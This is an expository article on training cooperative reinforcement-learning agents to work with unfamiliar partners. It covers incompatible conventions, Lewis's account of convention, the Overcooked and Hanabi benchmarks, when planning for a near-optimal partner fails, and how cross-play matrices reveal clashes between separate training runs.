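# Training Agents for Near-Optimal Partners: Incompatible Conventions and Partner Populations in Deep Reinforcement Learning

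## Shared rewards, joint policies and the two games used as tests

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent often has to work with partners who took no part in its training, either people or software that somebody else built, so whoever trains it must assume something about how those partners will behave. A common choice is the near-optimal-partner assumption, which holds that the partner will play its part in a joint solution whose payoff is close to the best possible. The assumption can fail even with a skilled partner, because a task may have several good solutions that are incompatible with each other. One remedy is to train the agent with a population of simulated partners who solve the task in different ways.

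### Two people in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and the pair earns one point. Otherwise they collide and the pair earns nothing.

| | Second person keeps left | Second person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First person keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First person keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

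Both people receive the number in the cell, so this is a common-payoff game, a task in which all agents receive the same reward. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), placed such games at one end of a spectrum that he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, with games of pure conflict at the other end. Most situations in life fall between the two. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, note that mixed motives introduce problems of trust, deception and commitment. In the corridor, neither person gains by misleading the other, and the only difficulty is matching their choices.

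A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. "Keep right" is a policy, and so is "keep right seven times in ten". For longer tasks, *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a policy as a map from the agent's whole history of observations and actions to a probability for each action it could take next. Using the history allows a policy to react, as in "drift to the right, but change over if the other person has already moved left" in a long corridor. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, and each of these policies is a component of it.

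The expected return J(π1, π2) is the total reward that the pair earns on average over one episode when the first agent follows policy π1 and the second follows π2. Written out for an episode that runs from step 0 to step T,

J(π1, π2) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)],

where s is the state of the task at each step, a is the pair of actions, R is the shared reward, and E is the average over all the chance in the task and in the two policies. Some researchers, among them Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The corridor has only one step. If the first person keeps right with probability p and the second with probability q, then J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

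A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given partner. If the partner keeps right seven times in ten, copying that habit earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while the best response, always keeping right, earns 0.7. Sriraman and colleagues define the best response to a population as the policy with the highest expected return when the partner is drawn at random from that population. Against ten people, of whom seven always keep right and three always keep left, the best response is again to keep right, which earns 0.7. An agent that could tell in time which kind of person was coming could earn more, up to the full point.

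How confident an agent must be about its partner depends on the stakes. In the corridor, an agent should keep right if it is more than 50 percent confident that its partner will too. Lewis gave a harsher case with two options. The reward is 3 if both choose the first and 1 if both choose the second. It is -26 if the agent chooses the first while its partner chooses the second, and 0 for the opposite mismatch. The first option is then the better choice only if the agent is more than 90 percent confident that its partner will choose it too. An agent that is 80 percent confident does better choosing the second.

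A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The corridor has three equilibria. Both people keep right in the first and both keep left in the second, and in either case the pair always earns its point. In the third, each person tosses a fair coin to choose a side, and they collide half the time. Neither has a reason to change, because every choice earns 0.5 on average against a coin-tosser. An equilibrium can therefore be suboptimal. The two perfect equilibria are also incompatible, because a person following one earns nothing with a partner following the other.

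### How an agent learns a policy

One can solve the corridor by inspection, but most tasks of interest have too many situations to list. For such tasks, researchers use deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table. The network receives an encoding of what the agent observes and outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays many episodes, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward than expected more probable and the rest less probable. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small so that a few unlucky episodes cannot ruin the policy. Sriraman and colleagues use PPO with a recurrent network, which has a memory, so that the agent's choices can depend on what its partner has done so far in the episode.

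In self-play, the learner controls and improves both players, and the goal of training is to find the joint policy that maximises J(π1, π2). When the two roles are interchangeable, one policy π can play both, and the goal is to maximise J(π, π). A single policy can also handle tasks with different roles if the learner takes a random role in each episode and its policy can depend on that role. In testing, an agent's self-play score is its score when paired with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with.

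### Conventions and focal points

Keeping right in corridors is a convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account of convention as arguably the received view. Lewis began with a situation that recurs in a population and has more than one good solution. A regularity in how people behave in that situation is a convention if everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. His fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, adds further conditions. People must have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions, and each must want everyone to conform as long as at least all but one do. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. There must also be an incompatible regularity that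 people would have been just as ready to follow if the others had followed it.

That rival makes a convention arbitrary, but it gives people no less reason to follow the convention. Few drivers care whether their country drives on the left or the right, but a driver who picks the other side will crash. The reason to conform is that everyone else does, whatever the rule's merits, and each act of conformity gives people more reason to expect the next one. Lewis considered the objection that drivers keep right because the police would otherwise stop them. He answered that if he expected the others to be on the left he would be there too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol".

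Two of Lewis's other points matter for artificial agents. Rival conventions can differ in quality, as long as each person would follow whichever one the others follow. A convention can also assign different actions to different people. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to expect the original caller to ring back while the other person waited. The reverse rule would have worked almost as well. If the two people had followed different rules, both would have rung or both would have waited.

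Precedent explains how a convention continues, but people sometimes coordinate without one. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York City if the two had arranged no place and could not communicate. A majority of his small, informal sample, probably people in New Haven, Connecticut, chose Grand Central Station. Meeting there is worth no more than meeting elsewhere, but the station stands out, and each person can expect the other to notice that it does. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Lewis remarked that a focal point could even be uniquely bad, as long as both sides notice what makes it unique and expect each other to notice it. Hu and colleagues point out that focal points usually depend on names and associations that people share from earlier life, and that two agents from separate training runs may share none.

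Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word "convention" more loosely than Lewis does. Sriraman and colleagues identify a convention with the set of policies that implement it, and they define policies as compatible or incompatible solely by whether they score well together. This definition leaves out expectations and common knowledge, conditions that philosophers have also questioned for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge argues that an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language still follows a convention, because they could have learned another language with similar effort. An agent that has only played with itself is in much the same position. *Convention for One Thought* goes further and argues that a single individual can have conventions, as arbitrary habits that coordinate a person's past and future selves.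 Self-play comes close to that case because one learner plays both sides.

### What each field assumes about the stranger

Two lines of research deal with agents that meet unfamiliar partners. The older one is ad hoc teamwork, which *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and a formal definition by Stone and colleagues in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists its three assumptions. The agent cannot coordinate with its teammates beforehand. It cannot change their policies, though its actions may influence what they do. All of them share an objective, but some may also have their own goals. The teammates must be able to contribute, but they need not be good at working with outsiders.

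In its original form, zero-shot coordination makes the stronger assumption that the unfamiliar partner was also trained by a method meant for meeting strangers. Hu and colleagues, who introduced it, imagined several companies that build self-driving cars separately and asked which learning method the companies should all adopt, given that they cannot agree on the resulting behaviour. The agents also meet with fixed policies and have no time to learn about each other first.

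Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination call for different approaches in a variant of the corridor from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), where two robots can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. For ad hoc teamwork, a designer would estimate how many robots swerve each way and train a best response to that mixture. A designer working on zero-shot coordination would look for a rule that succeeds if every designer arrives at it. Slowing down is a natural candidate because it needs no agreement about left and right.

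Later work uses the term "zero-shot coordination" in several senses. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) describes it as the case of a single teammate who is known to have computed an optimal solution, which is the strictest form of the near-optimal-partner assumption. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires only that the partners be unfamiliar, with no joint training, shared parameters or explicit protocols. Only this broad sense easily includes people, since nobody can choose how a human partner learned.

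### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup delivered earns 20 points for both cooks, and they try to deliver as many as they can within a time limit, which was 400 steps in the original experiments. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of it, such as by picking up an onion or setting it on a counter. Onions and dishes never run out.

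The original study used five kitchens, each of which makes coordination hard in its own way:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts one cook in a better place to fill pots and the other in a better place to deliver soups.
- *Coordination Ring* sends both cooks around a loop, where two who travel in opposite directions block each other. It is the corridor again, with soup.
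- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can finish a soup alone.
- *Counter Circuit* rewards a trick that is not obvious, which is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so their conventions concern routes and the division of labour. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a later version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen and the recipes change.

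### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards in games of two or three players and four in larger games.

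On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one partner's hand that matches it. This uses up one of the group's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack, and completing a stack also recovers a token. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the group's three lives.

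The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the group loses its third life, or one round after somebody draws the last card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules, a group that loses all its lives scores zero. Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research instead counted the cards played up to that point, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

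Tokens limit a group to at most 29 hints in a game, by Bard and colleagues' count, which is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Suppose a player points out a partner's only red card. The hint literally gives only the card's colour, but a partner who assumes that hints are meant to be useful will infer that the card is playable now, and will play it without knowing its rank. Players can also learn from the absence of a hint, since a player who could have given such a hint and did not has probably seen no card that called for one. This works only if both players interpret the signals in the same way. Another pair could just as well use colour hints to mark cards worth keeping, and a player from the first pair who joined a player from the second would lose lives by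 playing cards they were meant to keep.

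## When planning for a near-optimal partner is sound, and when it fails

Suppose a designer wants an agent to cooperate with strangers and knows only that the strangers are competent. A common recipe has three steps:

1. Find a joint policy (π1*, π2*) whose return is as close as possible to the maximum, by planning or by self-play.
2. Train agent 1 against π2*, or compute its best response to π2* directly. If the joint policy is exactly optimal, π1* is already such a best response.
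3. Discard π2* and deploy agent 1 with a stranger.

The third step relies on the near-optimal-partner assumption, which allows the stranger to play its part in any near-optimal joint policy. Agent 1 has prepared for only one such policy, so the recipe is sound only in tasks where this mismatch does no harm.

### Where the assumption comes from

Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) examines how far methods for a single decision-maker carry over to a team. If one controller chose every agent's action, the team would face an ordinary planning problem in which each option is a combination of actions, one per agent. The coordination problem arises when the agents choose separately. Each can work out which combinations are best, but if there are several, each must also guess which one the others will aim for.

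A designer can solve this coordination problem with a tie-breaking rule. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002), describe one of Boutilier's, in which the agents break ties using a fixed order of actions. Such a rule is itself a convention, and it works only if every agent's designer has adopted it. It can also fail when agents learn the payoffs from noisy experience, because they may never see a tie. When two people meet in a corridor, one might estimate the payoff of keeping left at 1.01 and keeping right at 0.99, while the other estimates the reverse. Each then sees a single best choice, so neither applies the rule.

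Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, introduced a learning method whose "friend" version takes for granted that the partner will do its part. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a1, a2). Each entry estimates the total reward that follows if the pair takes actions a1 and a2 in state s and plays optimally afterwards. When the pair receives reward R and arrives in state s′, the agent moves the entry towards

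R + γ · max Q(s′, b1, b2),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum runs over every pair of actions (b1, b2), including the partner's half, so the estimate presupposes that the partner will choose its half of the best pair. The "foe" version presupposes an adversary, and uses the most that the agent can guarantee whatever the other player does. For the corridor, the friend value is 1. The foe value is 0.5, which a person can guarantee by tossing a coin.

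The friend value is what two agents who share a convention would earn. Wang and Sandholm note that all optimal joint policies have the same table of these values. Even a perfect table therefore leaves the coordination problem unsolved, because an agent cannot use it to determine which optimal policy its partner follows.

Overestimating the value of one situation can also distort earlier decisions. Suppose the first agent must choose between the corridor and a detour that earns the pair 0.6 for certain. An agent that values the corridor at 1 will enter it, but with a stranger who is equally likely to keep to either side, the corridor is worth only 0.5 and the detour is better. Boutilier proposed in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999) that agents include the state of their coordination in the planning problem, so that they can decide whether to enter such a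 situation. Treutlein and colleagues describe the agents in this method as choosing at random among the optimal actions until they match. The corridor's value then depends on how many attempts they get. If the two people can back up after a collision and choose at random again, and each delay reduces the reward by 10 percent, the corridor's value V satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V. This gives V ≈ 0.91, which makes the corridor better than the detour.

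For Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues wrote a planner that assumes at every step that its partner is near-optimal. Before the game, it computes the best way for the two cooks to move from any pair of positions to any pair of destinations. During the game, it searches over combinations of larger actions, such as fetching an onion or serving a dish, for the best joint plan covering the next three deliveries. To save computation, the search ignores which way the cooks are facing and excludes putting things down on counters, so its plans are only near-optimal. The planner carries out the first action of its plan, observes what the partner did, and computes a new joint plan from the resulting state.

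A learned policy can fail when a partner leads it into states it didn't encounter in training. Replanning avoids this problem because the planner can start from any state. But each new plan still assumes that the partner will act optimally, however often the partner has departed from earlier plans, and the planner did much worse with a model of human play than with a copy of itself.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a kitchen where a person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that is not yet full. Because of the layout, the best plan is for the person to add an onion and the agent to serve the soup. But the person appears to be going for a dish. An agent that plans for an optimal partner predicts that the person will turn round for the onion, so it keeps walking towards a dish, and both end up fetching dishes while the pot still needs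 an onion.

### The condition for exactly optimal partners

Suppose first that the designer has found an exactly optimal joint policy, and that the stranger plays a component of one, possibly a different one. Let J* be the highest possible return, and let O be the set of joint policies that earn it. Let O1 and O2 be the sets of policies that agents 1 and 2, respectively, play in some member of O. The designer might end up with any policy in O1, and the stranger with any policy in O2.

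The recipe is therefore safe with every exactly optimal partner, whichever optimal joint policy the designer finds, if and only if every pair made of one policy from O1 and one from O2 earns J*. Let O1 × O2 be the set of all these pairs. It always contains O, because every optimal joint policy is one of the pairs. The pairs all earn J* exactly when they all belong to O, so the condition is equivalent to O = O1 × O2, which means that O is a product set. The same argument applies to larger teams, with one component for each agent.

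Two cooks who work in separate kitchens and share the total reward satisfy the condition. Their return is the sum of one part that depends only on the first cook's policy and another that depends only on the second's, so any optimal policy for one cook forms an optimal pair with any optimal policy for the other. A task with only one optimal joint policy also satisfies the condition. The corridor fails it because the optimal set contains only "both left" and "both right", while O1 × O2 also contains the two pairs that collide.

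A task can fail the condition and still offer a safe policy. Suppose the corridor has a doorway that the first person can step into, so that the second can pass on either side:

| | Second person keeps left | Second person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First person keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First person keeps right** | 0 | 1 |
| **First person steps into the doorway** | 1 | 1 |

The optimal set is still not a product set, because each of the first person's options is part of an optimal solution and two of the resulting pairs collide. Yet stepping into the doorway succeeds with every partner. The recipe does not favour the doorway, since all three options earn 1 with a suitable partner. To find this option reliably, a designer would have to test the first person's options against both kinds of partner.

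### Why competitive games are different

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, studied the same property for equilibria. He called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from any other equilibrium gives an equilibrium. By replacing one player's strategy at a time, he showed that the equilibria of a solvable game form a product set. Every two-player zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses, is solvable.

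A short proof shows why. Let u(x, y) be the first player's winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

The first inequality holds because x is a best response to y. The second holds because y′ is a best response to x′ and the second player wants u to be small. The same reasoning with the two equilibria exchanged gives

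u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

All four values must therefore be equal. The pair (x′, y) is also an equilibrium. Against y, the first player can win at most u(x, y), and x′ wins exactly that. Against x′, the second player cannot hold the first below u(x′, y′), and y holds the first to exactly that. The same argument shows that (x, y′) is an equilibrium.

In a common-payoff game, the second player wants u to be large, which reverses the second inequality. So u(x′, y) is at most u(x, y) and at most u(x′, y′). These inequalities give upper bounds on the mixed pair's payoff but no lower bound.

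Nash classified as unsolvable a game in which both players receive 1 if their choices match and -10 if they differ. Like the corridor, it has a third equilibrium in which each player tosses a coin, and here the average payoff is -4.5. A player who tosses a coin gets that average whatever the partner does, while a player who commits to one choice from an optimal pair may lose 10.

Nash's condition requires all equilibria to be interchangeable, including poor ones, but the recipe requires this only of the optimal joint policies. In another of his examples, both players receive 1 if both choose the first option, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the second option is also an equilibrium, so the game is unsolvable in Nash's sense. The recipe is still safe with an exactly optimal partner, because the game has only one optimal joint policy.

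Treutlein and colleagues use Nash's result to explain why the odd habits agents pick up in self-play do no harm in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, go and poker, at least against optimal opponents. Success in those games is therefore little evidence that the same training will produce a good teammate.

### Ten identical levers

Hu and colleagues reduced the problem to a one-shot game with no movement or hidden information. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The game has ten optimal joint policies, one for each lever. Taking each player's policy from any of these ten gives 100 pairs, of which 90 earn nothing.

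Suppose separate training runs settle on each lever equally often. Every agent then scores 1 with its training partner, but two agents from different runs match a tenth of the time, for an expected score of 0.1. An agent cannot do better by switching levers or choosing at random, because every lever has an expected score of 0.1 with a partner who is equally likely to pull any of them.

In larger teams, one outsider can ruin the result. Wang and Sandholm give a game in which three players each choose one of three actions. The team earns 10 if all three choose the same action, 5 if all three choose different ones, and -20 if exactly two agree. If two teammates share a convention for which action to choose and a newcomer follows a different one, the team earns -20. If the newcomer chooses at random, the team averages -10, barely better than the average of about -11.1 when all three choose at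 random.

Wang and Sandholm's own solution relies on repeated play. Each agent randomly samples the team's recent actions and chooses a best response to what the others did, favouring a repeat of an optimal combination once the team has found one. They proved that the team converges to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1, even if the agents do not know the payoffs at the start. An agent that meets its partners only once, with no practice beforehand, has no such history to sample.

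### A small difference in return, a large difference in policy

One might hope that a single best solution would remove the problem. Consider two levers, the first paying 1.00 on a match and the second 0.95:

| | Partner pulls the first lever | Partner pulls the second lever |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pulls the first lever** | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Agent pulls the second lever** | 0 | 0.95 |

The only optimal joint policy is for both players to pull the first lever, so the product-set condition holds and the agent coordinates with any exactly optimal partner. But a team that always pulls the second lever earns 0.95, so a stranger from that team counts as near-optimal under any assumption that tolerates a shortfall of 0.05. The agent pulls the first lever, the stranger pulls the second, and they earn 0.

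Making the tolerance smaller does not help. If the second lever gives a reward of 1 - ε, for any ε between 0 and 1, a stranger from the second-lever team is only ε short of optimal, but the pair still gets 0. The worst possible loss is 0 if the partner is exactly optimal, but it jumps to the full point as soon as the assumption allows any shortfall that a second lever could match. Similar returns do not imply similar policies, since the two teams get almost the same return but never choose the same action.

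A competent team could easily end up with the second lever, because both agents pulling it is a Nash equilibrium, and a method that improves one agent at a time can stop there. The first lever's higher payoff also gives little guidance to an agent that is unsure about its partner. The agent should pull the first lever only if it is more than about 48.7 percent confident that its partner will too, a threshold only slightly below the 50 percent needed in the corridor.

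This matters for the recipe because deep reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact optimum in a large task. When it doesn't, the designer's joint policy and the stranger's are both only approximately optimal, so the guarantee for exactly optimal partners does not apply.

### A bound based on what the partner does

Agent 1's loss is limited if its actual partner behaves similarly to the one it prepared for, but a similar return alone does not limit it. Treutlein and colleagues define the expected return as an average over complete histories of play, or trajectories. Let P(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ when agent 1 plays with the partner it prepared for, and let Q(τ) be its probability with the actual partner. Let G(τ) be the total reward along the trajectory, which lies between G_min and G_max.

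The change in expected return is the sum of (P(τ) - Q(τ)) × G(τ) over all trajectories. Because P and Q each add up to 1, subtracting G_min from every G(τ) leaves this sum unchanged. Each reward then lies between 0 and G_max - G_min. The sum is largest if every trajectory that is more likely under P has the highest reward and every other trajectory has the lowest. Therefore

loss ≤ (G_max - G_min) × TV(P, Q),

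where TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, found by adding up P(τ) - Q(τ) over the trajectories where P is larger. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no trajectory in common.

In the two-lever game, the agent prepared for a partner who always pulls the first lever but met one who always pulls the second. The distance between the two partners is 1 and returns range from 0 to 1, so the loss of 1 equals the bound. If the partner it met pulled the first lever nine times in ten, the distance and the loss would both be 0.1.

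If (π1*, π2*) is exactly optimal, the bound also limits the agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by playing a best response to its actual partner. No policy can earn more than J* with any partner, so the regret is at most the gap between J* and what the agent earned.

The distance depends only on what happens when these two agents play together. Two partners with very different policies can still give the same result if they differ only in situations that agent 1 never brings about. In long tasks, however, small differences add up. If the distance between the two partners' action probabilities is at most d in every situation, one can match up their random choices so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 - d, and over n steps with probability at least (1 - d)ⁿ. The distance between trajectories is therefore at most 1 - (1 - d)ⁿ. Over the 400 steps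 of an Overcooked episode, this bound is about 0.33 if d is 0.001 and about 0.98 if d is 0.01.

The second figure makes the bound almost useless, since it permits the loss of nearly the entire range of rewards. In that worst case, a single unexpected action loses everything. In a kitchen, a cook who hesitates for a moment usually delays the pair by a few steps. How much a departure reduces the reward depends on the task and can't be determined from the distance alone.

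### Partners who err and partners who follow another convention

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show what happens when a person makes a mistake. In both, the agent moves left or right and the person then replies. In the first tree, which is competitive, the agent goes right and expects 3, because the person's best reply is left. If the person goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7. In the second tree, both receive the same reward. The agent goes left, expecting the person to pick the branch worth 8. If the person picks the other branch, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

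No convention can justify the person's choice in the second tree, because the agent has already moved and the person is choosing only between 8 and 1. An agent can prepare for such mistakes by estimating how often they occur. If the person errs with probability e, going left is worth 8 - 7e on average. If going right were worth 5 for certain, going left would be better as long as e was below 3/7.

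In the game with ten equal levers, by contrast, a stranger who pulls a different lever has made no mistake. It earns the full point with teammates from its own training run, and more skill would not help the pair choose the same lever. Hanabi is a less artificial case. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use a "red" or "yellow" hint to signal that a partner's newest card is playable. No person would understand this at once, so a person who fails to play the card has not played badly.

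A single failed round may not show whether a partner errs often or follows a different convention. The partner's record with its usual teammates is more informative, because a partner who errs often will do poorly with them too, while one with a different convention may do very well. Whether a clash reflects a mistake also depends on the task. In the kitchen where the person went for a dish, the layout made that choice inefficient, so it was a mistake, though a predictable one. If both cooks had been equally well placed for both jobs, the same clash could have come from two equally good ways of dividing the work.

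A designer could prepare the agent for mistakes by adding random actions to the partner used in the second step of the recipe, but this may not help with different conventions. Suppose there are ten equal levers, and this training partner pulls the agreed lever 82 percent of the time and each of the others 2 percent of the time. The agent's best response is still to pull the agreed lever every time, which earns nothing with a stranger who always pulls another one.

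Training with ten partners, each assigned a different lever, would not help in this game either, because the agent must choose before it sees anything and every lever earns 0.1 on average against the mixture. Varied partners can help only if the task has an option that works with all of them, like the doorway, or if the agent can observe its partner's convention early enough to follow it.

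## How self-play settles on a convention, and what cross-play reveals

An agent trained in self-play ends up with a convention even if its designer never chose one. A version of the lever game with two levers instead of ten shows how this happens.

### Two equal levers

Two agents each pull the left or the right lever, earning 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 pulls left with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, so the expected return is J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), as in the corridor.

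A policy network usually outputs a number x, called a logit, which the agent converts into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A logit of 0 gives an even split, and a higher one makes left more likely. Training moves x in proportion to the slope of J, which is

dJ/dx = (dp/dx) × (dJ/dp) = p(1 − p) × (2q − 1).

The factor p(1 − p) is always positive, so it affects only the speed of learning. Agent 1 shifts towards left if q is above 1/2 and towards right if q is below it. Agent 2's gradient is q(1 − q)(2p − 1), so it responds to agent 1 in the same way. Each agent shifts towards the side the other currently favours, which gives the other more reason to keep favouring it.

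If p and q are both 1/2, both gradients are zero. This is the coin-tossing equilibrium from the corridor, and it is unstable. Let y be agent 2's logit. Near this equilibrium, the gradient for x is about y/8 and the gradient for y is about x/8, so x + y grows while x − y shrinks. If each update adds a tenth of the gradient, a small x + y doubles about every 56 updates.

With exact gradients, x + y never changes sign, so the starting point decides the outcome. The pair ends on the left lever if p + q starts above 1, and on the right lever if it starts below 1. Suppose p starts at 0.6 and q at 0.45. At first, agent 1 moves towards the right lever (gradient -0.024), while agent 2 moves about twice as fast towards the left (gradient 0.050). Soon q rises above 0.5, and from then on both agents move towards the left lever.

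In practice the starting point depends on the networks' random initial weights. A pair that starts at an even split will still leave it, because the algorithm estimates the gradient from a sample of games. If the agents match on left more often than on right in the first batch, both become more likely to pull left. Over many runs with no built-in bias toward either lever, about half end on each, so agents from separate runs average 0.5 when paired.

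Even when the levers are worth 1.00 and 0.95, a pair that starts with a modest preference for the worse one will settle on it.

### Hidden information multiplies the codes

When one agent knows something that its partner does not, the pair must also settle what each action means. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small signalling game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal. The pair receives a reward of 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5 and guarantees the pair a total of 5.

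Leave the wall aside for a moment. Let a be the probability that Alice turns the light on for a cat, and b the probability that she does so for a dog. Let c be the probability that Bob guesses "cat" when the light is on, and d the probability that he does so when it is off. If both animals are equally likely, Bob guesses correctly with probability

1/2 + (a − b)(c − d)/2.

The difference a − b measures how much the light depends on the animal, and c − d measures how much Bob's guess depends on the light. If c − d is slightly positive, Alice does better by raising a − b, and if it is slightly negative, she does better by lowering it. Bob's incentives mirror hers, so the feedback is the same as with the levers. This feedback leads to one of two perfect codes, in which a lit lamp means either "cat" or "dog". If Alice uses one code and Bob uses the other, they lose 10 every time.

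With n messages and n signals there are n! perfect codes, which is 120 for n = 5. Two codes picked at random give any signal the same meaning with probability 1/n, so on average they agree on one signal. A two-player game of Hanabi has ten possible hints, and a hint might prompt the partner to play or discard any of five cards, which makes ten possible responses. Assigning a different response to each hint gives 10!, or about 3.6 million, codes. Many would work badly, since a player can only give a hint that matches a card in the partner's hand. But agents can also let a hint's meaning depend on earlier play, which adds many more codes.

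Language models can clash over such a code without any training on the game. Hayler and colleagues paired Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, then chose "on" for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "on" for dog was "the natural convention". Removing the wall would have been safer than using either code.

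### Reading a cross-play matrix

Researchers look for such clashes by training the same algorithm several times and pairing the resulting agents. Suppose four runs of the two-lever game end with A and B on the left lever and C and D on the right. Each row gives the run that supplies the first player, and each column the run that supplies the second:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
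| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is a cross-play matrix. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the two usual summaries as follows, where S is the number of runs and M(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j:

self-play score = (1/S) × the sum of M(i, i) over all i

cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) × the sum of M(i, j) over all i ≠ j

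The self-play score is the average along the diagonal, here 1. The cross-play score is the average of the other 12 entries, here 4/12 or about 0.33. A large gap between them means agents depend on conventions from their own run.

The pattern of scores in the cross-play matrix contains more information than their averages. When runs that share a convention are placed next to each other, they form a square block of high scores around the diagonal. An agent with a convention of its own has a high score on the diagonal and low scores in the rest of its row and column. If its diagonal score is also low, the agent is weak. Entries (i, j) and (j, i) can differ when the two roles differ, as in some Overcooked kitchens.

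Blocks in a cross-play matrix can also group runs by training method. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) puts three runs from each of several methods in one matrix, where the diagonal blocks pair runs of the same method and the other blocks pair runs of different methods. High scores in the diagonal blocks and low scores elsewhere would mean that each method reliably produces a single convention, which differs from those of the other methods.

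An average cross-play score from only a few runs can be misleading. With four runs of the lever game, the score is 0.33 if the runs split evenly, 0.5 if they split three to one, and 1 if all four happen to agree. One weak run also affects many pairings. Wolski and colleagues found three noticeably weak agents among the eight from one version of their algorithm, and those three would take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairings of different runs. They therefore used each run in only one pairing when estimating the margin of error.

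### Hanabi scores since 2020

In 2020, Hu and colleagues measured the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi. They trained 12 agents, three with each of four network designs, using the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

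To see what had gone wrong, the researchers recorded how often each action followed each hint over 1,000 games of self-play. They compared the agent that did best in cross-play with its worst partner. The first agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took that hint to mean "play your second card". Each reading worked between agents from the same run, but a pair that mixed them would lose lives.

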